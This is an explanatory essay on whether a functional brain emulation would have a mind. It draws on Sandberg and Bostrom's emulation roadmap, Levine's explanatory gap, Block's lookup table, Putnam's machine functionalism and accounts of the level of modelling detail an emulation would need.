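# Would a functional simulation of the brain have a mind, and must we first know how the brain produces one?

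## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer, faithful enough that the model behaves much as the original would have. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. The proposal is an engineering one, but people often pair it with the philosophical claim that a computer model that copies a brain's wiring and the behaviour of its parts would have a mind, as the brain does. According to this claim, the model would have a mind even if nobody could say how brain activity gives rise to experience.

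The University of Western Australia's *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?* states the claim plainly and confidently. It describes a simulation with a piece of computer hardware for every neuron and every connection, which would "replicate your brain's structure and thereby replicate your conscious mind". Opponents object to the inference from replicating the structure to replicating the mind. They reply that without an explanation of how brains produce minds, we cannot know what to copy or whether the copy has a mind.

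### Neurons, wiring and minds

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells. When those signals add up to a certain threshold, the neuron fires, meaning it sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, tiny junctions where the pulse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, humans have about 86 billion neurons in their brains, compared with 70 million for a mouse, 140,000 for a fruit fly and about 300 for the roundworm *C. elegans*.

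A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. To make one, researchers cut preserved brain tissue into very thin slices, image each slice (usually with an electron microscope) and trace every fibre from one slice to the next. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), complete maps at this resolution exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

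To turn a wiring diagram into a model that runs, the modeller has to add a formula for each neuron that converts incoming pulses into outgoing ones. The formula contains adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or the time the cell needs to recover after firing. Schons estimates that even one modelled neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, and that a detailed one may have millions. Researchers set them by recording what neurons do in living animals, since dead tissue shows the connections but not the activity. In the claim, "the behaviour of its parts" means what these formulas describe.

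"Mind" here means thought, memory, desire and experience together. Experience is what it is like to be in a state, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, and it needs to be distinguished from the rest. Someone who treads on a nail pulls the foot back, remembers the nail and walks more carefully afterwards, but also has the experience of pain. One can at least describe a machine that does the first three things without feeling any pain. Writers differ on what counts as a mind. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of experts, define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, so a system that had other mental capacities but lacked this one would not count as a mind.

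### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes simulation from emulation, though many people use the words interchangeably. The field has largely kept the report's definitions. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation also mimics its internal causal dynamics, the series of states through which the system arrives at those results. The report also defines an emulation as a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of the original, and a simulation as a model that has only some of them.

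Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a system from only simulating it. For example, a mechanical adding machine adds 27 and 35 by turning its units wheel past 9 to 2, a lever carries one to the tens wheel, and the window shows 62. A printed table with the sum of every pair of numbers below 100 also gives 62. The table matches the machine on every sum it covers, but nothing in it corresponds to the wheels or the carrying. A computer program could instead keep track of the position of each wheel and of the lever. If the lever jams, the machine gives 52, and jamming the lever in the program gives 52 for the same reason, whereas the table has no lever to jam. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the program emulates the machine and the table only simulates it.

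A footnote in Sandberg and Bostrom gives the stricter version. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. One rule, f, takes the system from each state to the next, and another, g, turns the state into an output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has a state X of its own and its own two rules:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the original if the same series of inputs, from nearly the same starting state, yields the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, F = f "up to a bijective transformation", which means that the two rules are the same once we pair off the states of the one system with the states of the other. (The footnote's inequality in fact limits the distance between the states x and X, which asks for more than matching outputs; the words around it speak of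 outputs, and later users of the definition have followed the words.)

The pairing clause allows a computer to simulate the machine or a brain. A program can use binary numbers to represent the positions of the machine's wheels or the voltages of neurons, provided the numbers change from step to step as the positions or voltages do. The condition on F also rules out a model whose states follow a quite different course but whose output rule, G, is rigged to produce the right answers.

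Taken literally, the definition is too strict for brains. In a chaotic system, even the smallest initial difference between two copies grows until they behave differently, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. For such cases, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy may then diverge from the original, but only in ways that the original might itself have behaved.

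Whether a model is an emulation also depends on the grain, the level of detail at which we describe the original, and this matters for much of the later argument. The table has every property of the adding machine if we describe the machine only as something that takes two numbers and gives their sum, but the program lacks many of its properties if we include details as fine as the friction between its gears. The definition requires all the *relevant* properties, and Sandberg and Bostrom call the question of which ones are relevant "a crucial issue". We can choose a suitable grain for an adding machine because we know what we want from it, but the choice is much less obvious for a mind.

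The same distinction matters for people. Zanichelli and colleagues ask us to picture a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it would still be a simulation, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the possibility of consciousness in artificial systems, but grants that a device preserving only outward behaviour may lack the internal mechanism that consciousness requires.

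Strictly, then, the claim is about emulations, although people who make it often write "simulation". The University of Western Australia's article describes hardware with a part for every neuron and connection, which is an attempt at an emulation. Popular usage is looser still. A speaker quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* allows that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", because they reproduce some human behaviour. Schons denies that they are, since their architecture differs from the brain's, but the two agree on the facts and disagree only about what counts as a simulator.

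Existing brain models fall between pure simulation and emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set out a scale between the two, with separate dimensions for features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change. They rated published models and found none that scored highly on every dimension. They also distinguish whether a model counts as an emulation from how faithful it is, since a model could have all the right kinds of parts and still predict the animal's brain activity badly.

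### From a parts list to a mind

How would anyone tell that an emulation had succeeded? Sandberg and Bostrom answer with a ladder of criteria.

| Level | Name | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the brain's components at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain at high resolution |
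| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
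| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a normally human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective mental states of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The model is a continuation of the original person |

They point out that the lowest levels are only milestones on the way to an emulation. The tests for levels 3 to 5 are hard but familiar in kind, comparing the model's activity with a brain's and its behaviour with an animal's. People who knew a dog should be able to recognise its level 5 emulation. At its limit, the test for level 6a is a personalised Turing test, which the emulation passes if outsiders who know a person cannot tell its answers from that person's.

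The claim corresponds to level 6b, at which a model would be conscious in the way a normal human being is. Comparisons of activity or behaviour at the lower levels do not directly show whether a model has reached 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom include the top three levels, 6a, 6b and 6c, "for completeness", but call them poorly understood and say it is not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would lead to them. They do not examine these three levels, citing the conceptual difficulties of consciousness, and devote the rest of the roadmap to levels 1 to 5.

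They judge that everything up to 6a needs no strong metaphysical assumption, but that 6b needs multiple realisability, the claim that the same mental state can occur in different materials. They allow that a physical copy of a brain, matter for matter, would appear to meet every criterion except perhaps 6c. The doubt over 6b therefore applies to copies that leave something out or change the material, and a computer model does both.

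### The explanatory gap

Level 6b is much harder to judge than level 5 because we have no account of why a given physical state comes with a given experience. This is usually called the explanatory gap, a name from Levine (1983), *Materialism and Qualia*. Levine compares two statements, that heat is the motion of molecules and that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre). Once we see how moving molecules expand the mercury in a thermometer and cause sensations of warmth, the first statement explains all that we meant by heat except how the warmth feels, which is the problem of experience again. The second explains a good deal, such as how a pinprick leads to pulling the hand away, but not why the firing feels like pain, or like anything. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, drew a related but wider distinction. The "easy" problems concern what a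 system can do, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on its own states or directing attention, and we solve one by specifying a mechanism that does the job. Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two. The hard problem is to explain why doing any of this comes with experience, and it remains even after we have specified every mechanism.

Levine treats the gap as a gap in our understanding and does not infer from it that experience is non-physical. Some philosophers go further and argue that we should expect such a gap even if experience is wholly physical. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* describes this strategy, which places the gap between the concepts we use for physical processes and those we use for our own conscious states, not between the processes and the experience themselves.

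### Necessary for what?

The question whether we must first explain the mind runs together three different things for which an explanation might be necessary.

In living creatures, a mind can evidently arise without anyone knowing how the brain produces it. Chalmers observes that experience arises from a physical basis, although we have no good account of why or how. Whether the same holds for a computer model depends on which features of the brain give rise to experience, and that is the point in dispute.

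Another is for people to build the copy. Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* compares the task to making a car. Someone who knows how cars work can make one more easily than someone who has to scan an existing car and reproduce it without understanding it. Likewise, a neuroscientist who knew how the brain computes could leave out whatever was inessential. Understanding would therefore be useful, perhaps very useful, but the comparison doesn't show that it is necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that builders don't need a total understanding of the brain if they know its parts and how these interact, an assumption they call non-organicism. Jeffrey Brown, who works on wiring diagrams at MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks it is unclear how much we would need to know.

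The last is for people to know that the copy has a mind. Levine gives his own argument about this, in which we meet aliens who wince and complain as we do but have hydraulic nervous systems, with "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres fire. If we knew why the firing of C-fibres hurts, we could check whether the same explanation applied to the valves. Since we don't, we cannot say how similar to us a creature must be to feel pain, or in what respect, and Levine concludes that we cannot determine the facts about its experience. He wrote about aliens, but a brain copied into silicon would raise the same difficulty.

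Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. They could hold that a good enough copy would have experience whether or not anybody understood why, and that engineers could build it from a parts list, but that nobody could ever confirm the result. Someone else could hold that confirming the result is the smaller worry, because without a theory of experience the builders would not know which details to keep and would almost certainly leave out the ones that matter.

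## How functionalism differs from claims about brain simulation

Functionalism is a view about what mental states are. It includes no claims about neurons, computers or brain scans, and on its own it does not settle whether any particular model of a brain would have a mind. People who expect a brain emulation to have a mind often give functionalism as their reason, and many of their critics attack it. But concluding that an emulation would have a mind requires several more claims, and a person can accept some of these and reject the rest.

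Three imaginary systems help distinguish the claims. Each answers questions exactly as a woman named Bertha would. The first is a lookup table, an enormous list of conversations from which a simple machine reads its replies. The second is an emulation of Bertha's brain that runs on an ordinary computer and tracks every neuron and synapse. The third is a silicon brain, in which a chip replaces each neuron and wires connect the chips as synapses connect Bertha's neurons.

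### Behaviour and the lookup table

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, describes analytic behaviourism as the view that statements about mental states are shorthand for statements about behaviour. On this view, "Bertha is in pain" means that she winces, complains and reaches for the aspirin, or would do so in the right circumstances. A behaviourist would say that all three systems have Bertha's mental states, at least as far as conversation can reveal them, because the systems' inner workings make no difference.

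The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show or admit it. There could also be perfect actors who show every sign of pain and feel none. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised a different difficulty for defining mental states by behaviour. Block illustrates it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an ice cream cone. Someone who wants ice cream will take the cone you offer only if she believes it is ice cream, not axle grease, and doesn't mind owing you a favour. Her behaviour depends on her other mental states as well as her desire, so we cannot define the desire by behaviour alone.

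Block thinks these objections work against behaviourism about pain, belief and desire but don't rule it out for intelligence, meaning thought or reason. An actor can fake pain, but it is hard to see how anything could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. A behaviourist might therefore hold only that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block devised the lookup table as a counterexample to this view.

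Only so many sentences can be typed in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking themselves what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the questioner types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the questioner responds, the machine does the same with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. Nobody could build this machine, because even with only ten choices for each word, a 3,000-word conversation could go 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If it existed, it would always reply sensibly, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply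 in advance.

Block answers the objection that he has just given the word "intelligent" a new meaning by describing a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. We take him for a genius until we learn his method, and then we change our minds about him without changing what we mean by "intelligent". Block allows that Martians who process information quite differently from us could be just as intelligent. He claims only that some ways of producing the answers don't count as intelligent. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If he is right, the example doesn't show that intelligence depends on anything beyond behaviour. But Block's argument is about intelligence. Behaviourism about experience faces a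 problem either way, because the actor who fakes pain shows the behaviour without the experience.

### Causal roles and machine tables

A functionalist defines pain by its whole causal role, including its effects on other mental states. Injury typically causes pain, which in turn causes wincing, worry, distraction and a desire for it to stop. A super-spartan, who never shows pain, still has a state that does most of this, so a functionalist can count him as being in pain. Chandaria and colleagues compare this to defining a heart as anything that pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium.

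*The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) gave the view a precise form, called machine functionalism. For example, a machine might sell a ticket for two coins. If it receives a coin in state A, it moves to state B without issuing a ticket. If it receives a coin in state B, it issues a ticket and returns to state A. These rules are its machine table, and they fully define what it is to be in state B. Levers, chips or a clerk with a pencil could all implement the table. In Putnam's tables, a state and an input together may determine only the probabilities of the next state and of each output.

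Putnam proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that being in pain is a state of this kind. On this hypothesis, a creature that can feel pain has a certain kind of table, and none of its parts has such a table of its own. The condition on parts prevents a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. A creature is in pain when, and only when, some of its inputs belong to a certain set. Putnam admitted that this was vague. He suggested that the table would need something like an order of preferences, with those inputs ranked very low, as well as an ability to learn from experience and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

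The lookup table also has a machine table, but it differs from Bertha's. Its state at any moment is its place in the conversation so far, and each remark moves it to a new place it will never return to. Nothing in it corresponds to a belief that persists while the topic changes and later combines with a new desire. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block that it has no intelligence. But Block did mean the example to count against functionalists who defend their view by insisting that inner differences with no effect on behaviour can't matter.

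Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation gives two rules, one for the next state and one for the output, which together amount to a machine table without the probabilities. An emulation of Bertha's brain follows the same table as her brain, at whatever level of detail the modellers chose, so if following that table is what puts Bertha in pain, the emulation should be in pain too.

Putnam points out that a single system can realise many machine tables at once. Bertha's brain follows one that lists the states of her neurons, another that lists the states of her molecules, and perhaps another whose states are things like hunger and suspicion. Machine functionalists believe that one such table matters for pain, but their view doesn't require it to be the table for neurons. Putnam expected the right table to come from psychology, in the form of laws that hold across species.

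### One state in different materials

Putnam was arguing against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. Anyone who holds that theory must find a state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and in no creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam allowed that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved eyes of nearly the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the theory makes the same claim about every psychological state, so it is false if mammals and octopuses share even one, such as hunger, that has a different physical basis in each. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that we could find one. Hungry or thirsty animals are more likely to share a functional state than a physical one, because we already identify hunger and thirst by their function. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it tried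 to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough.

The argument supports multiple realisability, but it gives less support to the idea that silicon could have a mind. Octopuses and mammals both have living neurons, and a state that occurs in both kinds of brain might still not occur in a chip. Chandaria and colleagues warn against confusing the claim that different materials can realise a state with the claim that any material can. The point about thirst is also limited, because it concerns how we identify thirsty animals, which we do without knowing what their thirst feels like.

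Functionalism does not require that minds be physical. Putnam remarks that a body together with a soul, if souls exist, could follow a machine table.

### The right computation

Computational functionalists add that the roles that matter are computational, so carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind. Some functionalists disagree. If part of pain's role is to release hormones and help keep a body alive, then a program that only processes information about hormones doesn't fill that role. One could also believe that brains compute but deny that the computing is what makes their states mental.

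Chandaria and colleagues suspect that the view owes some of its popularity among computer scientists to the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. This thesis is about procedures, not physical objects, so it does not show that a computer can do whatever a brain does. That conclusion needs a much stronger physical thesis, that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as we like. Chandaria and colleagues then separate three claims on which computational functionalism rests, each of which a critic could dispute independently.

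One claim about brain simulation is that the brain's relevant dynamics are computable. The physicist Roger Penrose denies this because he thinks consciousness exploits physical processes that no computer can calculate. Most scientists treat the brain as an ordinary classical system. They can cite Max Tegmark's calculation that delicate quantum states in the brain would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neural activity takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Penrose's allies dispute the figure. Hava Siegelmann raised a doubt that doesn't depend on quantum physics, arguing that networks whose connection strengths are exact real numbers, with infinitely many digits, could in principle compute things that a Turing machine cannot. But neurons are noisy, and the noise would probably obscure the distant digits.

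Another claim is that the simulation is tractable, meaning that some machine we could physically build could run it. A computable process may still need more computation than any such machine could perform. If thinking depended on quantum states spread over many particles, the computation needed to simulate it on an ordinary computer would grow exponentially with the number of particles.

Finally, the simulation has to preserve whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. Suppose a model reproduces the average firing rate of every neuron but not the timing of individual pulses. If mental states depend on that timing, the model fails this requirement, however fast it runs.

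Tractability matters to anyone who hopes to build an emulation, but it has little to do with what a mind is, since a computation could be enough for a mind even if no machine could ever run one second of it. The claim about preservation rests on the assumption that mental states depend on functional organisation. Someone who thinks that experience needs living tissue could accept that a computer can simulate the brain and keep all of its functional organisation, yet deny that the simulation feels anything.

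### Why neurons?

To call a brain emulation conscious because it copies the neurons, we need a claim about grain. Let d(s) be the description of a system's state s at the level of neurons, covering which are connected, how strongly and what each is doing. Let E(s) be the system's experience. The claim that neuron-level organisation fixes experience is then:

if d(s) = d(s′), then E(s) = E(s′)

The claim leaves open whether two systems with different neuron-level descriptions differ in experience, so it has no consequences for the lookup table, which contains nothing like neurons.

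Chandaria and colleagues define the critical level as the coarsest level of description that keeps everything relevant to consciousness. If this level is coarser than neurons, for instance if only the signals between brain regions matter, a neuron-by-neuron copy includes unnecessary detail but omits nothing relevant. If it is finer, the copy may leave out something essential. Functionalism leaves both possibilities open.

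Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, describes a position he calls subneural functionalism. Its adherents agree that mental states are functional states but think the parts that fill the roles are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. He suggests it as the best fallback for functionalists, since chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can change how a neuron behaves but do not appear in a connectome. A subneural functionalist could accept everything in Putnam's paper and still expect the emulation of Bertha to fail, because it copied the wrong table. A more detailed model could persuade her, but the smaller the parts, the more a scan has to record, and Mandelbaum thinks engineers will be unable to make a molecule-for-molecule copy for a very long time.

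The roles might also extend into the body and its surroundings. Some philosophers hold that moving about and handling things are part of thinking and not just aids to it. Mandelbaum regards this as a minor obstacle, since anyone able to copy a whole brain could presumably give it a simulated body and objects to handle.

### Experience by natural law

Someone can also expect an emulation to have experience without being a functionalist about experience. Chalmers takes experience to be a further property of the world, distinct from any physical or functional property, and thinks laws of nature connect it to physical systems. Chandaria and colleagues explain that, on this view, the connection holds in our world but did not have to. Something with exactly Bertha's organisation might have no experience in a world with different laws, so experience cannot be the organisation itself. But if the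 laws of our world attach experience to organisation, whatever the material, an emulation with the right organisation will have experience. Chalmers argues that our laws do this, using a thought experiment in which chips replace neurons one at a time.

Putnam distinguishes saying that light always accompanies electromagnetic radiation, which leaves open what makes it do so, from saying that light *is* electromagnetic radiation, which leaves nothing further to ask. Functionalists similarly say that pain is a functional state, while Chalmers says that experience always accompanies a certain functional organisation because of the laws of nature. They can still agree completely about which machines feel pain. An argument showing that experience is something more than a function would therefore refute functionalism about experience, but not the case for conscious emulations.

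### Belief, experience and the theories of consciousness

Functionalism can also be true of one part of the mind and false of another. Mandelbaum finds it convincing for beliefs. If a state was never caused by perception, never combined with desires to produce action, and never served as a premise in reasoning, it is hard to see how it could be a belief. He thinks it is much less obvious that seeing something as green is a matter of what the state does.

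Someone who accepts functionalism only for beliefs might expect Bertha's emulation to know where she left her keys but feel nothing when it finds them. Mandelbaum doubts whether this position is stable. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without experience might have no desires. On many accounts, a state is a belief partly because it works with desires to cause action, so an emulation without desires would have no beliefs either.

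According to Mandelbaum, whether a copy of the brain's wiring would have experience depends on which theory of consciousness is true. He considers what he takes to be the three main ones. In higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the system has a thought about it. Bertha's itch, for example, is conscious because another of her mental states represents her as having an itch. In global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes at once, such as reasoning, speech and the control of movement. Mandelbaum counts both theories as functional, since monitoring a state and making it widely available are things a system does, and many kinds of machinery could do them. The biological theory, which he takes from Block, instead ties consciousness to the particular machinery of our brains, in which signals pass back and forth between electrical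 and chemical form.

The biological theory draws support from an experiment by George Sperling (1960), who briefly showed people three rows of four letters. Those who were then given a cue to one row could report three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Those given no cue could report only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that people consciously see all the letters but can think about and report only a few, so experience includes more than the access that functional theories identify with it. Other researchers think the cue's success with any row suggests that each letter was available for report until the others crowded it out, and Mandelbaum takes availability to be what global workspace theory requires.

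Which theories belong in each group depends partly on how one reads them. Mandelbaum notes in passing that a higher-order theorist could in principle reject functionalism, though he can think of none who does. Chandaria and colleagues construct a stricter version of global workspace theory that requires the hardware itself to have the right causal structure, so a program that describes the broadcasting isn't enough. Even if a functional theory is true, a connectome may not be enough to reproduce consciousness. Mandelbaum suggests that global workspace theory would allow us to do so by uploading a connectome, but this holds only if a model built from the wiring would do the broadcasting.

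### Building one

The claim that engineers can emulate a brain in practice is independent of all these views about minds. Mandelbaum cites Sandberg's 2014 estimate of a 50 per cent chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. Sandberg could be right even if the emulations had no experience, and he could be wrong even if functionalism is true, for example because the scans would have to record far more than anyone can manage.

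A 2009 blog post in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, argued that the emulation project assumes that the mind is a computer. On this account, the builders would have to find the mind's program, the basic instructions the brain uses to run it, the structures that carry out those instructions, and the physical properties of the brain that a simulation can ignore. A physicist replied in the comments by asking whether a jet engine is a Turing machine, and whether a computer can simulate a jet engine. He had a point, because we can simulate an engine without supposing that it runs a program. But the builders would still have to know which physical properties they could ignore. The post also leaves open whether a computer running the mind's program would be conscious.

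The table below applies each position to the three systems and asks whether they would have Bertha's experience.

| Position | Lookup table | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Silicon brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functionalism about causal roles | No | Yes, if copying the neurons copies the roles | Yes, on the same condition |
| Machine functionalism | No | Yes, if it follows the machine table that matters | Yes, on the same condition |
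| Computational functionalism | No | Yes, if it carries out the right computation | Yes, on the same condition |
| Neuron-level organisation fixes experience | No verdict | Yes, if running the model counts as having the organisation | Yes |
| Natural laws attach experience to organisation (Chalmers) | No reason to expect it | Yes, if it has the organisation that the laws require | Yes, on the same condition |
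| Subneural functionalism | No | Not unless the model goes below the neuron | Not unless the chips copy what lies below the neuron |
| Biological theory (Block) | No | No | No |
| Emulation is possible in practice | No verdict | We can build it, but no verdict on its experience | No verdict |

Most of the positions treat the emulation and the silicon brain alike. The claim about neuron-level organisation is the exception, because it isn't obvious that a running program has that organisation. In the silicon brain, one chip acts directly on the next, as one neuron does on another. In the emulation, the neurons are numbers in an ordinary computer's memory, and a processor fetches them, calculates their new values and puts them back. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation allows this, since a change in the number for one neuron still leads to the right change in the number for the next.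 Proponents of integrated information theory think this is not enough, because they hold that experience depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another. They could accept that the silicon brain has Bertha's experience but deny that the emulation does, although both carry out the same computation and give the same answers.

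## Copying a brain without understanding it

The engineering case for brain emulation doesn't start from functionalism or any other view of what a mind is. It starts from the fact that people can copy things they don't understand. For example, a Jacquard loom weaves patterned cloth from a chain of punched cards. Where a card has a hole, the loom lifts a certain thread, and where it has none, the thread stays down. Someone could copy the cards hole by hole and weave the same cloth on another loom without knowing that the pattern was a peacock. Sandberg and Bostrom think engineers could copy a brain in roughly this way. Put in order, their argument runs:

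1. A brain consists of parts. A scan and laboratory measurements could give us a database that records what each part is, what state it is in and what it connects to.
2. Each part changes from moment to moment by local update rules, which depend on its own state and on what reaches it from other parts. We can learn these rules by studying the parts. (This is the assumption of component tractability.)
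3. At some scale between atoms and the whole brain, we can ignore everything smaller and still predict what happens at that scale and above. The database and the rules can stop there. (This is scale separation.)
4. A computer that we could actually build can apply the rules to the database.
5. What the whole brain does follows from the parts, the rules and the signals that arrive from the body.
6. So the computer would do what the brain does, including things that nobody has explained.

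Non-organicism is the assumption that builders need only the knowledge in steps 1 and 2. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Builders could have all of the first kind of knowledge without knowing how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of neurons that fire in rhythm. Suppose this rhythm binds separate features, such as redness and roundness, into the idea of a ball. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce it too, even if the modellers have never heard of it.

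None of the six steps mentions experience. To conclude that the computer would have a mind, we must also assume that the scale in step 3 is fine enough to determine experience as well as behaviour, and that experience can occur in a different material. Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim to have shown this. They assume only that a database at the right scale is enough to meet "one or more of the higher criteria" in their ranking of success, which might not include mind emulation.

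### Where the copying can stop

Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if step 3 is false. The loom clearly has a suitable scale, because a hole lifts its thread whatever the molecules in the card are doing. Sandberg and Bostrom also give the example of a laser. Vast numbers of its atoms interact with light, but physicists can predict how the beam grows and decays from equations that don't include the atoms. Similarly, we can predict a computer's next string of bits without following its electric currents. But nobody can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without simulating its small-scale motion too.

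It isn't clear which of these the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed, so a small disturbance can sometimes grow into a difference in behaviour. This counts against leaving individual neurons out of a simulation, but is little help in deciding how much detail is needed within them. They suggest that a simple formula for how signals change a synapse might replace the chemistry inside it. Or modellers might be able to track a chemical's concentration rather than its individual molecules.

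Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their scale of levels of detail from one proposed by John Fiala, who attended the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap. The scale's numbers are unrelated to those of the success criteria. From level 4 to level 10, each level adds detail to the one before.

| Level of detail | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI programs |
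| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, wired in the way typical of the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual pulses and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane) and chemical modulation |
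| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where these complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

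Builders who choose a lower level in the table need more computing power but less understanding of the brain. To write a level 1 model, they would have to know what each area of the brain computes, which is probably very complicated, whereas the basic mechanics of molecules is well-known physics. The data they need from scanning also changes, from a small amount of complex information to an enormous amount of simple information, such as the types and positions of molecules.

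In an informal poll, workshop participants generally agreed that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6, and a scan that resolves details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped that a higher-level model would be enough. Another two thought that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, but that later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything a cell's chemistry contributes to its computation would probably take level 6 or lower.

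The poll is weak evidence even about behaviour, since it records what a small group of invited experts guessed in 2007. It is weaker still about experience, because the workshop deliberately avoided the philosophy of mind. Zanichelli and colleagues, writing later, still call the choice of biological details "a central, unresolved question". Their requirements for a minimal emulation, which correspond to roughly level 5 or 6, include a complete and verified connectome, neurons divided into compartments, several interacting systems of chemical modulation, and connections that can grow and disappear. Schons offers his own list but says no official one exists.

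### What the builders still have to understand

Sandberg and Bostrom write that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Builders need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and they must know something about large-scale phenomena, such as sleep, to test whether the running model behaves properly. Someone copying the loom's cards must likewise know that the pattern depends on the holes, not the card's colour, and must be able to recognise whether the cloth shows a peacock. The roadmap therefore requires broad knowledge of the brain's small parts and some knowledge of its overall activity, but far less than a full account of how the parts produce that activity.

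Recording the parts may also be harder than step 1 suggests. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recordings of neural activity often fail to determine a model's adjustable numbers, because different sets of numbers fit the same recordings. To narrow these down, experimenters have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. They can't do this on a large enough scale in a human brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how the structure of a cell or synapse relates to what it does, and applying the results to larger brains. If the plan works, builders could infer a synapse's strength from a scan without learning why anyone feels pain.

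### Neurons are unexplained too

Our having no idea how a perfect silicon copy of a brain could have experience doesn't by itself show that it would have none, because we have no idea how neurons could produce experience either, and brains have it anyway. Chalmers (2014) makes this comparison in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his 2010 paper on the singularity, where he writes that "the gap is just as wide in both cases".

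Eric Mandelbaum is much less hopeful about emulation than Chalmers, but he makes a similar point in *Everything and More*. Block has argued that the explanatory gap supports the biological theory of consciousness, because if consciousness were a functional property, there would be no obvious reason for a gap. Mandelbaum doesn't see how this helps the biological theory, which leaves the same gap.

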